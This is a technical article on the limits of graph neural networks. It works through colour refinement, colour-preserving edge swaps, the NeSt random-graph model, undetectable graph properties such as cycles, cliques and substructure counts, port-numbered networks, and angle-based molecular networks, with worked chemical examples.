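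Swapping two edges can turn one molecule into another. The carbon skeleton of 2-methylpentane is the chain 1–2–3–4–5 with a sixth carbon attached to carbon 2. If the bonds 2–1 and 3–4 are replaced with 2–4 and 3–1, carbon 2 has the neighbours 3, 4 and 6, and carbons 3 and 4 each carry one further carbon. The result is the skeleton of 3-methylpentane, a different compound with the same formula, C₆H₁₄.

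```
2-methylpentane            3-methylpentane

1 ── 2 ── 3 ── 4 ── 5      1 ── 3 ── 2 ── 4 ── 5
     │                               │
     6                               6
```

The carbons have no distinguishing features and every carbon keeps its degree, so the pair meets all the conditions of the definition. If every carbon starts with the value 1 and each layer adds a carbon's own value to the sum of its neighbours' values, the results are:

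| Carbon | After layer 1, 2-methyl | After layer 1, 3-methyl | After layer 2, 2-methyl | After layer 2, 3-methyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 46 | 46 |

The first layer gives every carbon the same value in both molecules, as the theorem predicts. After the second layer, carbon 2 has the value 11 in one molecule and 12 in the other, because the swap replaces a neighbour of degree 1 with one of degree 2. The totals both happen to be 46, so a sum readout with these weights separates the molecules only after the third layer, when the totals are 132 and 134. A GIN with suitable weights needs only two layers, because two rounds of colour refinement separate the graphs.

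Both skeletons are trees. Colour refinement separates any two non-isomorphic trees, so every swap that turns a tree into a non-isomorphic one is a counterexample to the theorem.

The experiments in the same paper also fit the theorem badly. Ai and colleagues built a synthetic dataset of such pairs, SPNG, and measured how well several networks fit the training data. GIN reached 95.6% and GCN 91.1%, while three other networks scored between 64% and 72%. Only their own architecture, which adds information about subgraphs, reached 100%. If the two graphs of each pair belong to different classes, a network that cannot separate them cannot score above 50%. Ai and colleagues explain the high scores by saying that GIN and GCN capture information from several steps away, which makes them somewhat robust to the problem. But their theorem covers networks of any depth, so information from further away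 should not help. More likely, many of the swaps in the dataset did not preserve colours, and GIN and GCN could separate those pairs in the ordinary way.

With the colour condition added, the theorem is true, but a definition based on one swap still misses many pairs of indistinguishable graphs. Sato gives another pair of molecules, decaprismane and dodecahedrane, which both have the formula C₂₀H₂₀. Every carbon in both has three carbon neighbours, so no standard GNN can separate them. The carbons of decaprismane form two ten-membered rings, one above the other, with ten bonds between them, which creates ten four-membered rings. Dodecahedrane is made of five-membered rings and has no four-membered ones. A swap adds two bonds, and each bond in decaprismane belongs to at most two of the four-membered rings, so a single swap can create at most four of the ten. Turning dodecahedrane into decaprismane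 therefore takes at least three swaps.

### Colour-preserving swaps reach every indistinguishable graph

Stamm and colleagues proved that any number of swaps will do, although their aim was to generate random networks, not to study GNNs.

Networks are usually compared with random graphs from the configuration model, the uniform distribution over all graphs with given degrees. For a network $G$ and a depth $d$, the NeSt (neighbourhood structure) model of Stamm and colleagues is the uniform distribution over all graphs on the same nodes in which every node has the same colour as in $G$ after $d$ rounds of colour refinement. With $d=1$ and equal starting colours, this is the configuration model, because one round records only the degrees. Each further round preserves more of each node's surroundings and leaves fewer graphs to choose from.

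The algorithm starts from $G$ itself:

1. Run colour refinement for $d-1$ rounds.
2. Sort the edges into groups according to the colours of their two ends.
3. Within a group, pick two edges at random. Swap their ends if the four ends are different nodes and neither of the new edges exists yet.
4. Repeat step 3 a number of times proportional to the number of edges in the group.

If a group's edges join nodes of two different colours, only one of the two possible reconnections gives edges that still join those colours, so the algorithm uses that one. If the edges join nodes of the same colour, it can use either. A swap in one group doesn't affect the others, so the algorithm can process all the groups in parallel.

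The stable colours of decalin divide its eleven carbon–carbon bonds into four groups. One bond joins the two junctions, four join a junction to a near carbon, four join a near carbon to a far one, and two join far carbons to each other. The four near carbons can divide between the two junctions in 6 ways, the near and far carbons can pair up in 24 ways, and the far carbons can pair up among themselves in 3 ways, so 6 × 24 × 3 = 432 labelled graphs have this colouring. Two of the three ways to pair the far carbons link the junctions through chains of four carbons, which gives decalin. The third leads each chain back to the junction it came from, which gives bicyclopentyl. So 288 of the graphs are decalin, 144 are bicyclopentyl, and no other structure has the same colouring.

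Theorem 3.1 in the paper states that the algorithm samples uniformly from all labelled graphs with the given colours. In the example, it would return bicyclopentyl a third of the time. The proof shows that the process can reach every graph in the set, is as likely to move from one graph to another as to move back, and sometimes stays at the same graph. Together, these properties make all graphs in the set equally likely in the long run.

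The last two parts depend on how the algorithm treats rejected swaps. *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences* (2021) gives the rule that a rejected swap counts as a step in which the process stays at the current graph. For example, the graphs on six labelled nodes in which every node has degree 2 consist of 60 six-cycles and 10 pairs of triangles, so a uniform sampler should return two triangles about 14% of the time. All 18 possible swaps go through from two triangles, but only 12 go through from a six-cycle. A program that tried again after each rejection without counting it as a step would visit graphs in proportion to the number of swaps that go through, so it would return two triangles 20% of the time.

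Repeated swaps are guaranteed to give uniform results only in the long run. Penschuck and colleagues report that proven bounds on how many swaps are enough exist only for special classes of graphs and are impractically high, but that a constant number of swaps per edge often gives sufficiently uniform results in practice.

The first part of the proof matters most for GNNs. Suppose $G$ and $H$ have the same nodes and every node has the same colour in both. Consider one group of edges. A node's colour determines how many neighbours of each colour it has, so each node has equally many edges of this group in $G$ and in $H$. If $G$ has an edge $u$–$v$ that $H$ lacks, then $H$ must have an edge $u$–$w$ that $G$ lacks. By the same reasoning at $w$, $G$ has an edge $x$–$w$ that $H$ lacks. Swapping $u$–$v$ and $x$–$w$ for $u$–$w$ and $x$–$v$ gives $G$ the edge $u$–$w$ and brings it closer to $H$.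 If $x$–$v$ already exists, this swap is not possible, and the proof has to find a different $x$. Repeating the step turns $G$ into $H$ in at most $|D|/2 - 1$ swaps, where $D$ is the set of edges that occur in only one of the two graphs.

Any two indistinguishable graphs have the same number of nodes of each colour, so we can label them in a way that gives nodes with the same label the same colour. The theorem then applies, and a series of colour-preserving swaps connects the two graphs. Every graph along the way has the same colouring and therefore gets the same representation. The skeletons of decaprismane and dodecahedrane have 30 bonds each, so $D$ has at most 60 members and at most 29 swaps turn one into the other.

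Swapping edges between nodes of matching colours generates all the pairs of graphs that standard GNNs cannot separate, and only those pairs. This gives the edge swap a larger role than Ai and colleagues gave it, but under a stricter condition. Without matching colours, a swap may change the representations, as the two methylpentanes show.

*Efficient Sampling of Temporal Networks with Preserved Causality Structure* (Stamm, Naima and Schaub, 2025) develops a version for networks with timestamped edges, such as records of phone calls. A node's colour in this version depends only on the contacts it can reach later in time. Pluska and Malhotra also use colour refinement to extend the configuration model, but their refined configuration model generates large random graphs from scratch instead of rewiring a given one.

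### What the swaps keep in real networks

Stamm and colleagues tested their model on centrality measures, which give each node a score for its importance. PageRank, which Larry Page, Sergey Brin and two colleagues developed to rank web pages, is the best known. It starts with equal scores and repeatedly replaces the score of each node $v$ with

$$\alpha \sum_{u \to v} \frac{x_u}{\mathrm{outdeg}(u)} + \frac{1-\alpha}{n},$$

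where the sum runs over the nodes $u$ that link to $v$, $x_u$ is the current score of $u$, $\mathrm{outdeg}(u)$ is the number of links that leave $u$, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.85. The formula has the form of a GNN layer with fixed weights. The induction that keeps GNN vectors unchanged therefore keeps PageRank scores unchanged as well, as long as the starting colours record the out-degrees and colour refinement follows the incoming links.

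Their Theorem 4.1 states that nodes with the same stable colour have the same PageRank and the same Katz centrality, which counts the walks that end at a node and gives long walks less weight. With suitable choices of which links the colours take into account, such nodes also have the same eigenvector centrality and the same hub and authority scores in the HITS method. This holds whether the two nodes are in the original network or in a rewired one.

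If the swaps preserve the colours only up to depth $d$, the first $d$ updates of PageRank still agree, so only later updates can make the final scores differ. Stamm and colleagues proved that the sum of the differences over all nodes is at most $2\alpha^{d+1}$. With $\alpha = 0.85$, this bound is about 1.4 for $d=1$ and 1.0 for $d=3$. The guarantee is weak at small depths, because any two sets of PageRank scores differ by at most 2 in total.

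The errors on real networks were far below the guaranteed bound. For example, on HepPh, a network of 421,578 citations among 34,546 physics papers, the largest error in any paper's PageRank at depth 1 was just under 0.002. This is large, since the average score in a network of this size is about 0.00003. At depth 2 the largest error was about a thousand times smaller, and at depth 3 it was below $10^{-16}$, the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic.

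HepPh is also the network where this result is least informative. Stamm and colleagues found that its rewired versions had a high edge overlap with the original at larger depths, and a network that keeps most of its edges will naturally keep its PageRank scores. They point out that colour refinement can give a node a unique colour, for instance if no other node has the same degree. That node's edges then cannot be swapped, because a colour-preserving swap needs a second node of the same colour to trade neighbours with.

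The other networks are better evidence. They ranged from a karate club with 34 members and 78 friendships to the social network Pokec, with 1.6 million users and 30.6 million links. Over 100 samples of each network, the errors in all the centrality measures fell as the depth increased, and a large reduction generally took a depth of at least three. For most networks, the samples still differed considerably from the original. In AstroPh, a network of 18,772 collaborating physicists, they remained quite different even at the greatest depth, so the swaps had moved many edges while the centralities stayed the same.

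The method is also fast enough for large networks. Its main competitor in the comparison was an exponential random graph model, which can favour networks whose PageRank is close to the original's. That model has to recompute PageRank after every change, and it was already too slow for a phone-call network with 36,595 nodes.

Stamm and colleagues note that a GNN with $d$ layers and identical starting vectors cannot distinguish between the graphs their model produces at depth $d$, and they suggest using the model to create difficult benchmarks for GNNs. Such a benchmark would avoid the weakness of the SPNG data, because the colour condition guarantees that a GNN of that depth cannot distinguish the two graphs in any pair. Each pair would still need to be checked for isomorphism, since a random series of swaps on decalin ends in decalin two times out of three.

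## Which properties of a graph can the network not detect?

A colour-preserving swap keeps every node's degree and centrality scores, but it can turn two small rings into one large one. The graph's representation stays the same, so no standard GNN can detect the change. More generally, if a GNN cannot tell two graphs apart, it cannot detect any property in which they differ.

Garg and colleagues say that a network decides a property if it gives different representations to any two graphs that differ in that property. A class of networks cannot decide a property if no network in the class does. The network need not output the property's value, since a further function could compute the value from the representation. But if two graphs with different values share a representation, no later step can recover the difference. One pair of graphs is enough to prove that standard GNNs cannot decide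 a property, if the graphs differ in the property but every standard GNN gives them the same representation.

### Rings, distances and connectedness

The main example in Garg and colleagues' proof compares two separate four-cycles with one eight-cycle. Both graphs have eight nodes of degree 2, so colour refinement cannot separate them. Node features don't necessarily help. Suppose the nodes of each four-cycle carry the features A, B, C and D in order, and the same sequence runs twice around the eight-cycle. Every A then has one B and one D as neighbours in both graphs, and the neighbours of the other letters also match.

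The girth of a graph is the length of its shortest cycle, and the circumference is the length of its longest. The distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. The diameter is the largest distance in the graph. The radius is the distance from the most central node to the node farthest from it. The table also gives these values for the carbon skeletons of decalin and bicyclopentyl, the two molecules that colour refinement cannot separate.

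| Property | Two four-cycles | Eight-cycle | Decalin | Bicyclopentyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girth | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Circumference | 4 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Diameter | infinite | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Radius | infinite | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Number of cycles | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The two four-cycles differ from the eight-cycle in every row, but their diameter and radius are infinite only because the graph is disconnected. The network cannot detect these two properties on connected graphs either, as decaprismane and dodecahedrane show. (Decalin and bicyclopentyl have equal diameters and equal radii.) The carbon farthest from any given carbon is 6 steps away in decaprismane and 5 in dodecahedrane. All carbons within each molecule are equivalent, so these numbers are both the diameter and the radius.

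*Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, adds bi-connectedness to the list. A graph is bi-connected if removing any one node leaves it connected. Decalin's skeleton is bi-connected, but bicyclopentyl's is not, because removing one of its junction carbons separates the rest of that carbon's ring from the other ring.

Standard GNNs also fail on some problems that classical algorithms solve easily. A minimum spanning tree is the set of edges with the smallest total weight that connects all the nodes of a weighted graph. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) showed that standard GNNs cannot approximate this total weight on all graphs. For example, give the bond between the junction carbons in decalin and bicyclopentyl a weight of 10, and every other bond a weight of 1. Decalin's carbons can be connected by nine bonds of weight 1,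 for a total of 9. In bicyclopentyl, the bond of weight 10 is the only link between the rings, so the total is 18. Corresponding carbons have the same bond weights in both molecules, so giving the network the weights as input does not help it tell the molecules apart.

Finding distances from a single marked node is easier than finding the diameter. Each node stores the length of the shortest path found so far from the marked node. In every round, it adds each neighbour's value to the length of the connecting edge, takes the minimum of these sums, and replaces its own value if the minimum is smaller. This is the Bellman–Ford algorithm, and each round has the form of a GNN layer with the minimum as its aggregation. A standard GNN cannot compute the diameter because that requires the distances from every node, and the network has no way to keep track of which node a distance started from.

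Unique node features would remove that obstacle, but a network could still be too small to compute some properties. *What graph neural networks cannot learn* (Loukas, 2019) studies networks whose nodes all have distinct features. For graphs with $n$ nodes and diameter $\delta$, a network with vectors of width $w$ in some cases needs a depth of order at least $n/(w \log n) + \delta$ to compute the diameter. The graphs in these cases have a constant diameter, so the depth is not needed to carry information over long distances. A network of fixed depth and width fails on large enough graphs of this kind, even though it can tell all their nodes apart.

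### Cycles that share an edge, and cliques

According to Garg and colleagues, the network also cannot detect whether a graph contains two cycles that share an edge, or whether it contains a clique of a given size. A clique is a set of nodes in which every two are neighbours.

One construction starts from a four-cycle A–B–C–D with an extra edge B–D, which splits it into two triangles. The first graph consists of two copies of this shape. The second graph replaces the edges B₁–D₁ and B₂–D₂ with B₁–D₂ and B₂–D₁. This swap preserves colours, so the network cannot distinguish the two graphs. The first graph contains four triangles and the second contains none, so the network cannot detect whether a graph contains a triangle.

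That proves the result for triangles but not for cycles that share an edge. Garg and colleagues say the second graph has no such cycles, but its six-cycle A₁–B₁–D₂–A₂–B₂–D₁ shares the edge A₁–B₁ with the four-cycle A₁–B₁–C₁–D₁. No other second graph would have worked. Any graph indistinguishable from the first has eight nodes, ten edges and no node of degree above 3. Ten edges on eight nodes create at least three cycles. If no two cycles shared an edge, no two could share a node either, because that node would need degree 4. The three cycles would then need at least nine nodes.

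The claim itself is still true. Decalin's two six-membered rings share a bond, while the two rings of bicyclopentyl have no bond in common.

To show that the network cannot detect four-node cliques, Garg and colleagues add the edges A₁–C₁ and A₂–C₂ to both graphs. Each half of the first graph becomes a four-clique. The second graph contains no four-clique because it still lacks B₁–D₁ and B₂–D₂, yet the network cannot tell the two graphs apart.

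### Counting small patterns

Chemists and network scientists often want to count small patterns, such as particular groups of atoms or triangles of friends. *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (Chen, Villar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways of counting. A subgraph count includes every copy of the pattern, even if the graph has extra edges between the copy's nodes. An induced count includes only copies without extra edges. A triangle contains the three-node path three times as a subgraph but never as an induced subgraph, because the ends of the path are always neighbours.

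Chen and colleagues also define counting more loosely than Garg and colleagues define deciding. They require only that, for any two graphs with different counts, some network in the class separates them, and this network can differ from pair to pair. If no network in the class can separate two graphs that differ in the property, the class fails under both definitions. For positive results, Chen and colleagues show that the two definitions are equivalent on a finite set of graphs, because one larger network can run the separate networks in parallel and combine their outputs.

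"Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?" (Chen et al., 2020) proves that no standard GNN can count the induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes, whether or not the nodes and edges have features. Suppose the pattern has two nodes, 1 and 2, that are not neighbours, and take two copies of it. The first graph adds the edge 1–2 inside each copy, so neither copy is induced any more. The second graph instead joins node 1 of each copy to node 2 of the other, which leaves both copies intact. The two graphs differ by a colour-preserving swap, so a standard GNN cannot tell them apart, yet the first has no induced copy of the pattern and the second has at least two.

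A clique has no pair of non-adjacent nodes, so the construction instead starts with two separate copies of the clique, removes one edge from each, and reconnects the endpoints with two edges between the copies. For the triangle, this again gives the two triangles and the six-cycle. For the three-node path, the general construction gives the same two graphs with their roles reversed.

*Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation* (2025) states the limit without the word "connected", for all patterns with three or more nodes. The six-cycle and the two triangles confirm this for every pattern on three nodes:

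| Induced pattern on three nodes | Six-cycle | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0 | 2 |
| Path | 6 | 0 |
| One edge and a separate node | 12 | 18 |
| No edges | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

Subgraph counts are sometimes easier. Standard GNNs can count stars, each made up of a centre joined to some number of leaves. A node of degree 5, for example, is the centre of $\binom{5}{3} = 10$ stars with three leaves, so one layer can compute each node's contribution and a sum readout can add them up. Chen and colleagues extend this to stars with specified node and edge features. Jegelka lists stars as an exception to the limit on induced counts, but the exception applies only to subgraph counts. For example, the three-node path is a star, but its induced count is 6 in one of our graphs and 0 in the other.

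Stars are almost the only patterns that work. Arvind, Fuhlbrück and colleagues (2018), in *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance*, determined every pattern whose subgraph count always agrees in two graphs that colour refinement cannot separate, when the nodes have no features. Apart from isolated nodes, which can be added freely, the patterns are the stars and the pair of disjoint edges. The list of degrees already determines all these counts:

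$$\mathrm{sub}(K_{1,s}, G) = \sum_{v} \binom{\deg v}{s}, \qquad \mathrm{sub}(2K_2, G) = \binom{m}{2} - \sum_v \binom{\deg v}{2}.$$

Here $K_{1,s}$ is the star with $s$ leaves, $2K_2$ is a pair of disjoint edges, and $m$ is the number of edges in $G$. The second formula holds because any two edges either share a node, forming a star with two leaves, or are disjoint.

Colour refinement records far more than the degrees, including the number of homomorphisms from every tree to the graph. It does not always determine how often a tree appears as a subgraph, because a homomorphism may send two nodes of the tree to the same node. For example, the six-cycle and the two triangles both have 12 three-step walks that never turn straight back. In the six-cycle, each walk follows a path of four different nodes, and each path can be walked in two directions, so there are 6 such paths. In the triangles,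 each walk returns to its starting point, so there are none. Colour refinement determines the total number of these walks but not how many return to their starting point.

Arvind and colleagues' general criterion follows the same idea. Colour refinement fixes the count of a pattern exactly when merging non-neighbouring nodes of the pattern never creates a cycle. Merging two leaves of a star only gives a smaller star. Merging the ends of a four-node path gives a triangle, and so does joining three disjoint edges end to end. The six-cycle has two sets of three disjoint edges, while the two triangles have none.

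Colour refinement can detect few patterns that it cannot also count. Arvind and colleagues found only three: a three-node path with one separate edge, a three-node path with two separate edges, and two separate three-node paths. A six-cycle contains the first of these 12 times, and two separate triangles contain it 18 times. Colour refinement can never detect a pattern that contains a cycle. If the pattern has $k$ nodes, it occurs in any collection of $k$-cliques, but an equally large graph with the same degrees can avoid cycles of the required length. For the triangle, four separate triangles and three separate four-cycles form such a pair.

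*Homomorphism Indistinguishability and Game Comonads for Restricted Conjunction and Requantification* (2025) extends this kind of characterisation to a limited number of refinement rounds, and so to networks of limited depth.

All these patterns are easy to count by other means. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix. If every node starts with the value 1 and each layer sums the neighbours' values, a node's value after three layers is the sum of its row in $A^3$, which counts all three-step walks from the node. Counting triangles requires the diagonal entry by itself, which counts only the walks that return to the node. In both of our graphs every row of $A^3$ sums to 8, but the diagonal entries are 0 in the six-cycle and 2 in the triangles. *Random Probing for Structural Self-Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes this failure as message passing's inability to isolate a node's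 interaction with itself. Navuluru and colleagues note that a readout that uses the adjacency matrix directly can isolate it.

Colouring pairs of nodes instead of single nodes also detects more properties. Arvind and colleagues proved that Weisfeiler and Leman's original procedure, which colours pairs, determines a graph's girth and the number of cycles of each length up to seven, but not the number of eight-cycles. *Homomorphism Expressivity of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks* (2025) shows that networks given information from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the graph's matrix can also count cycles up to length seven.

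### Predicting a number that the network cannot count

Chen and colleagues also trained networks to count triangles and three-leaf stars in two collections of random graphs. One contained Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which each pair of nodes is joined independently with the same probability, and the other contained random regular graphs, in which all nodes have the same degree. The table gives the mean squared error on unseen graphs divided by the variance of the true counts, so a model that always predicted the average count would score about 1. Each value is the median of five training runs.

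| Network | Triangles, Erdős–Rényi | Stars, Erdős–Rényi | Triangles, regular | Stars, regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.827 | 0.455 | 2.05 | 2.80 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.148 | below 0.001 | 0.521 | below 0.001 |
| GIN | 0.125 | below 0.001 | 0.474 | below 0.001 |
| PPGN | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

PPGN, a more computationally demanding network that keeps a vector for every pair of nodes, can provably count triangles. GIN and GraphSAGE learned to count stars almost perfectly, as the theorem allows, but did much worse on triangles. GCN failed at both tasks, and on the regular graphs it did worse than always predicting the average. The theorem about stars shows only that some message-passing network can count them, so particular architectures can still fail.

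The result for GIN on Erdős–Rényi graphs needs explaining, since a network that cannot count triangles still accounted for about 87% of the variance in their number. The degrees can explain most of this. Let $p$ be the probability of an edge, and for each pair of nodes $e$ let $x_e$ be $1-p$ if the pair is joined and $-p$ if it is not. The number of triangles in a graph with $n$ nodes is then

$$T = \binom{n}{3}p^3 + p^2(n-2)\sum_e x_e + p\sum_{e \sim f} x_e x_f + \sum_{\text{triples}} x_e x_f x_g,$$

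where $e \sim f$ means that two pairs share a node, and the last sum runs over all sets of three nodes and their three pairs. The degrees determine everything except the last sum. The three sums are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. For graphs with ten nodes and $p = 0.3$, the terms contribute 4.90, 1.43 and 1.11 to the variance. A network that used nothing but the degrees could therefore reach an error of 0.15 on such graphs, close to GIN's 0.125. In regular graphs the degrees carry less information, and GIN's error was almost four times as large.

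A theorem shows that no standard GNN can count the triangles in every graph. In an experiment on one collection of random graphs, GIN still predicted the number of triangles fairly well. The calculation makes it plausible, but does not prove, that GIN used the degrees to do this. Chen and colleagues say that their theory covers the worst case and cannot predict average performance.

A network can also make good predictions without relying on a correlate. If graphs with different triangle counts always have different stable colours in a finite collection, some standard GNN can approximate the counts on that collection to any accuracy. Colour refinement distinguishes all non-isomorphic trees, so the same is true of every property on a finite collection of trees. Navuluru and colleagues point to work from 2025 on which patterns ordinary message passing can count when the graphs satisfy certain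 structural conditions. How often real collections contain indistinguishable graphs is therefore a separate question from what a network can do on all graphs. Even when a collection contains none, the guarantee covers only the graphs in that collection, and a network that matches their counts may fail on others.

Edge swaps provide a direct check on a trained network that predicts triangle counts. Colour-preserving swaps can change the number of triangles in a test graph, but the network's prediction stays exactly the same. The network's error on at least one of the two graphs must therefore be at least half the difference between their counts. If the counts differ by 6, for example, the error on one of them is at least 3.

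Whether a network's failure to detect a property matters depends on the task. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) concludes that the limiting factor in many node-classification problems is the amount of data or over-smoothing, in which the vectors of different nodes become too similar as layers are added. For molecular properties that depend on counting rings, it concludes that the limiting factor is expressive power.

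## Does telling a node's neighbours apart solve the problem?

A standard GNN combines the vectors from a node's neighbours without regard to which neighbour sent which, so an obvious remedy is to tell the neighbours apart. Researchers have tried numbering the edges at each node and, when the nodes have positions in space, using the angles between edges. Both methods separate some graphs that a standard GNN cannot, but neither separates all of them. Numbering also creates a new problem, because the network can then give the same graph two different representations.

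### Numbering the edges at each node

The idea comes from distributed computing, where identical processors can tell their own ports apart. A port numbering gives each node $v$ the ports $(v, 1)$ to $(v, \deg(v))$, and $p(u,i) = (v,j)$ means that a message sent from port $i$ of $u$ arrives at port $j$ of $v$. The numbering is consistent if $p(p(u,i)) = (u,i)$ for every port, which means that a node sends and receives along an edge through the same port.

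Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2019), in *Approximation Ratios of Graph Neural Networks for Combinatorial Problems*, built the consistent port numbering GNN (CPNGNN) on this idea. It first computes any consistent numbering, which takes linear time, and then updates each node by

$$h_v^{(t)} = \max\big(0,\ W\,[\,h_v^{(t-1)},\, h_{u_1}^{(t-1)},\, j_1,\, h_{u_2}^{(t-1)},\, j_2,\, \dots\,]\big).$$

Here $u_i$ is the neighbour at port $i$ of $v$, and $j_i$ is the same edge's port number at $u_i$. The square brackets denote concatenation, with zeros added at the end for nodes of low degree, so the result depends on the order of the neighbours.

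Whether port numbers help depends on how they are assigned. The table compares two rules on the six-cycle 1–2–3–4–5–6 and the pair of triangles 1–2–3 and 4–5–6, counting edges by the port numbers at their two ends. Under the "lower name first" rule, each node gives port 1 to its neighbour with the lower node number. Under the "round the ring" rule, each node gives port 1 to the next node in a fixed direction round its cycle and port 2 to the previous one.

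| Rule | Graph | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower name first | Six-cycle | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Lower name first | Two triangles | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Round the ring | Six-cycle | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Round the ring | Two triangles | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Under the first rule, one layer can tell the two graphs apart. If every node starts with the value 1, the layer $\max(0,\ 2h_v - j_1)$ gives 1 to a node whose port 1 leads to another port 1, and 0 to every other node. These values sum to 2 for the six-cycle and 4 for the triangles. Under the second rule, every port 1 leads to a port 2 and every port 2 to a port 1, so all nodes in both graphs keep equal vectors at every layer.

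Garg and colleagues prove the same two facts as their Propositions 1 and 2, using the same pair of graphs with nodes of types B, C and D in each triangle. In their first numbering, the two triangles have different port numbers, and one D node reaches its B neighbour through port 2, while its counterpart in the six-cycle uses port 1. Copying one triangle's numbers onto the other removes this difference, and no CPNGNN can then tell the graphs apart.

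### One graph, two representations

In the table, the same layer gives the six-cycle a total of 2 under one rule and 0 under the other. Because the same graph can produce different outputs, a difference between two outputs no longer proves that the graphs differ.

This seems to clash with a theorem of Sato and colleagues that CPNGNNs can solve strictly more problems than standard GNNs. But by their definition, a network solves a problem only if its answer is acceptable for every consistent numbering. In their example, the task is to pick exactly one leaf of a star, and any leaf is acceptable. A standard GNN gives all the leaves the same vector, so it picks all or none. A CPNGNN can pick the leaf at port 1 of the centre, whichever leaf that is.

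Whether a graph contains a triangle doesn't depend on how each node's neighbours are numbered. The round-the-ring rule makes our two graphs look alike, though only one contains a triangle, so no CPNGNN can detect triangles correctly under every numbering. The same method works for any graph whose nodes all have the same even degree. By a theorem of Petersen, the edges of such a graph can be split into sets of cycles, with every node in exactly one cycle of each set. Applying the round-the-ring rule to each set makes all nodes look alike.

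Port numbers also help little with some classical problems. If the ports of a six-cycle are numbered in the same direction around the ring, a CPNGNN must select all six nodes or none.

- A dominating set contains or touches every node. Two nodes are enough for the six-cycle, so choosing six is three times too many.
- A vertex cover contains at least one end of every edge. Three nodes are enough, so choosing six is twice too many.
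- A matching is a set of edges that share no nodes. The network can choose all the edges, which is not a matching, or none, when three are possible.

Sato and colleagues proved that these are the worst cases in general. For graphs with maximum degree $\Delta$, the best ratio a CPNGNN can guarantee is $\Delta + 1$ for dominating sets and 2 for vertex covers, and it cannot guarantee any constant ratio for matchings. Choosing every node already achieves $\Delta + 1$ for dominating sets. Adding a colour to each node's input features helps more than the ports do. If each node has one of two colours, chosen so that every node has a neighbour of the other colour, the ratio for dominating sets falls to $(\Delta+1)/2$.

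### When every port-numbered network fails

Colour refinement identifies the graphs that standard GNNs cannot tell apart, and a version with port numbers does the same for CPNGNNs. Suppose we can sort the nodes of two port-numbered graphs into types so that nodes of the same type have the same features and, for each $i$, port $i$ of every node of a given type leads to the same port number at the same type of neighbour. If both graphs have the same number of nodes of each type, no CPNGNN can tell them apart. The proof is the same induction as for colour refinement, with lists in place of multisets.

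Garg and colleagues call such graphs port-locally isomorphic, but their formal definition is stricter. It requires a map $f$ from the nodes of one graph onto all the nodes of the other, such that whenever port $i$ of $u$ leads to port $k$ of $v$, port $i$ of $f(u)$ leads to port $k$ of $f(v)$. It also requires such a map in the opposite direction. Between finite graphs, both maps can exist only if the graphs have equally many nodes. Then $f$ pairs the nodes one to one and sends every edge to an edge, so the graphs are isomorphic. Read literally, the definition therefore excludes the paper's own examples. The paper also mentions a description that works, under which the two graphs have equal collections of computation trees with port numbers on their edges. This agrees with the sorting into types.

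Garg and colleagues apply the idea to two four-cycles and an eight-cycle in their Proposition 4. They number the ports so that the edges around each cycle alternate between having port 1 at both ends and port 2 at both ends. In both graphs, every port then leads to a port with the same number. Using similar numberings for other pairs of graphs, they show that a CPNGNN can fail on all the properties that they proved standard GNNs cannot decide, from girth to cliques. Each result holds for some numberings, and a different numbering may let a CPNGNN tell the same graphs apart.

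### Averaging or learning the numbering

Garg and colleagues suggest trying several random numberings, or learning one together with the network's weights. Learning one is difficult because a standard GNN that scores the neighbours to decide their order gives both neighbours of a node in the six-cycle the same score, so the order still depends on an arbitrary tie-break.

Averaging the output over all numberings removes its dependence on the numbering, and the average can still tell the two triangles from the six-cycle. In a triangle, node 3 always gives different numbers to its edges with nodes 1 and 2. Node 1 receives one number directly and the other through node 2, so after two layers it can check whether they differ. In the six-cycle, nodes 6 and 3 assign the corresponding numbers, which differ in only half of all numberings. The check therefore averages 1 in the triangles and ½ in the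 six-cycle.

The obstacle is the amount of computation. A node of degree $d$ has $d!$ possible numberings of its neighbours, so the six-cycle has $2^6 = 64$ numberings. The carbon skeleton of decaprismane, with 20 nodes of degree 3, has $6^{20}$, or about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$. Sato's survey describes a related method, relational pooling, which numbers all the nodes of the graph and averages over every order. For 15 nodes that is about $1.3 \times 10^{12}$ orders. In practice a program has to sample a few orders, so the output again depends partly on chance.

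### Angles between bonds

Atoms in a molecule have positions, and positions distinguish neighbours without any arbitrary numbering. DimeNet, a network designed for molecules, keeps a vector for each direction along each edge. Its message from $u$ to $v$ is

$$m_{uv}^{(t)} = f_1\Big(m_{uv}^{(t-1)},\ \sum_{w \in N(u)\setminus\{v\}} f_2\big(m_{wu}^{(t-1)},\, e_{uv},\, a_{wuv}\big)\Big),$$

where $e_{uv}$ encodes the distance from $u$ to $v$, and $a_{wuv}$ combines the angle at $u$ between $w$ and $v$ with the distance from $w$ to $u$. A node's vector is the sum of its incoming messages. The sum ignores the order of the neighbours, so DimeNet keeps local permutation invariance, and its output does not change when the molecule rotates.

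Two four-cycles drawn as regular polygons with sides of length 1 have angles of 90°, and an eight-cycle drawn the same way has angles of 135°, so DimeNet separates the two graphs in one layer. Edge lengths alone would not separate them. Joshi, Bodnar and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Expressive Power of Geometric Graph Neural Networks* that if all edges have the same length, a network that uses only edge lengths separates exactly the graphs that colour refinement separates.

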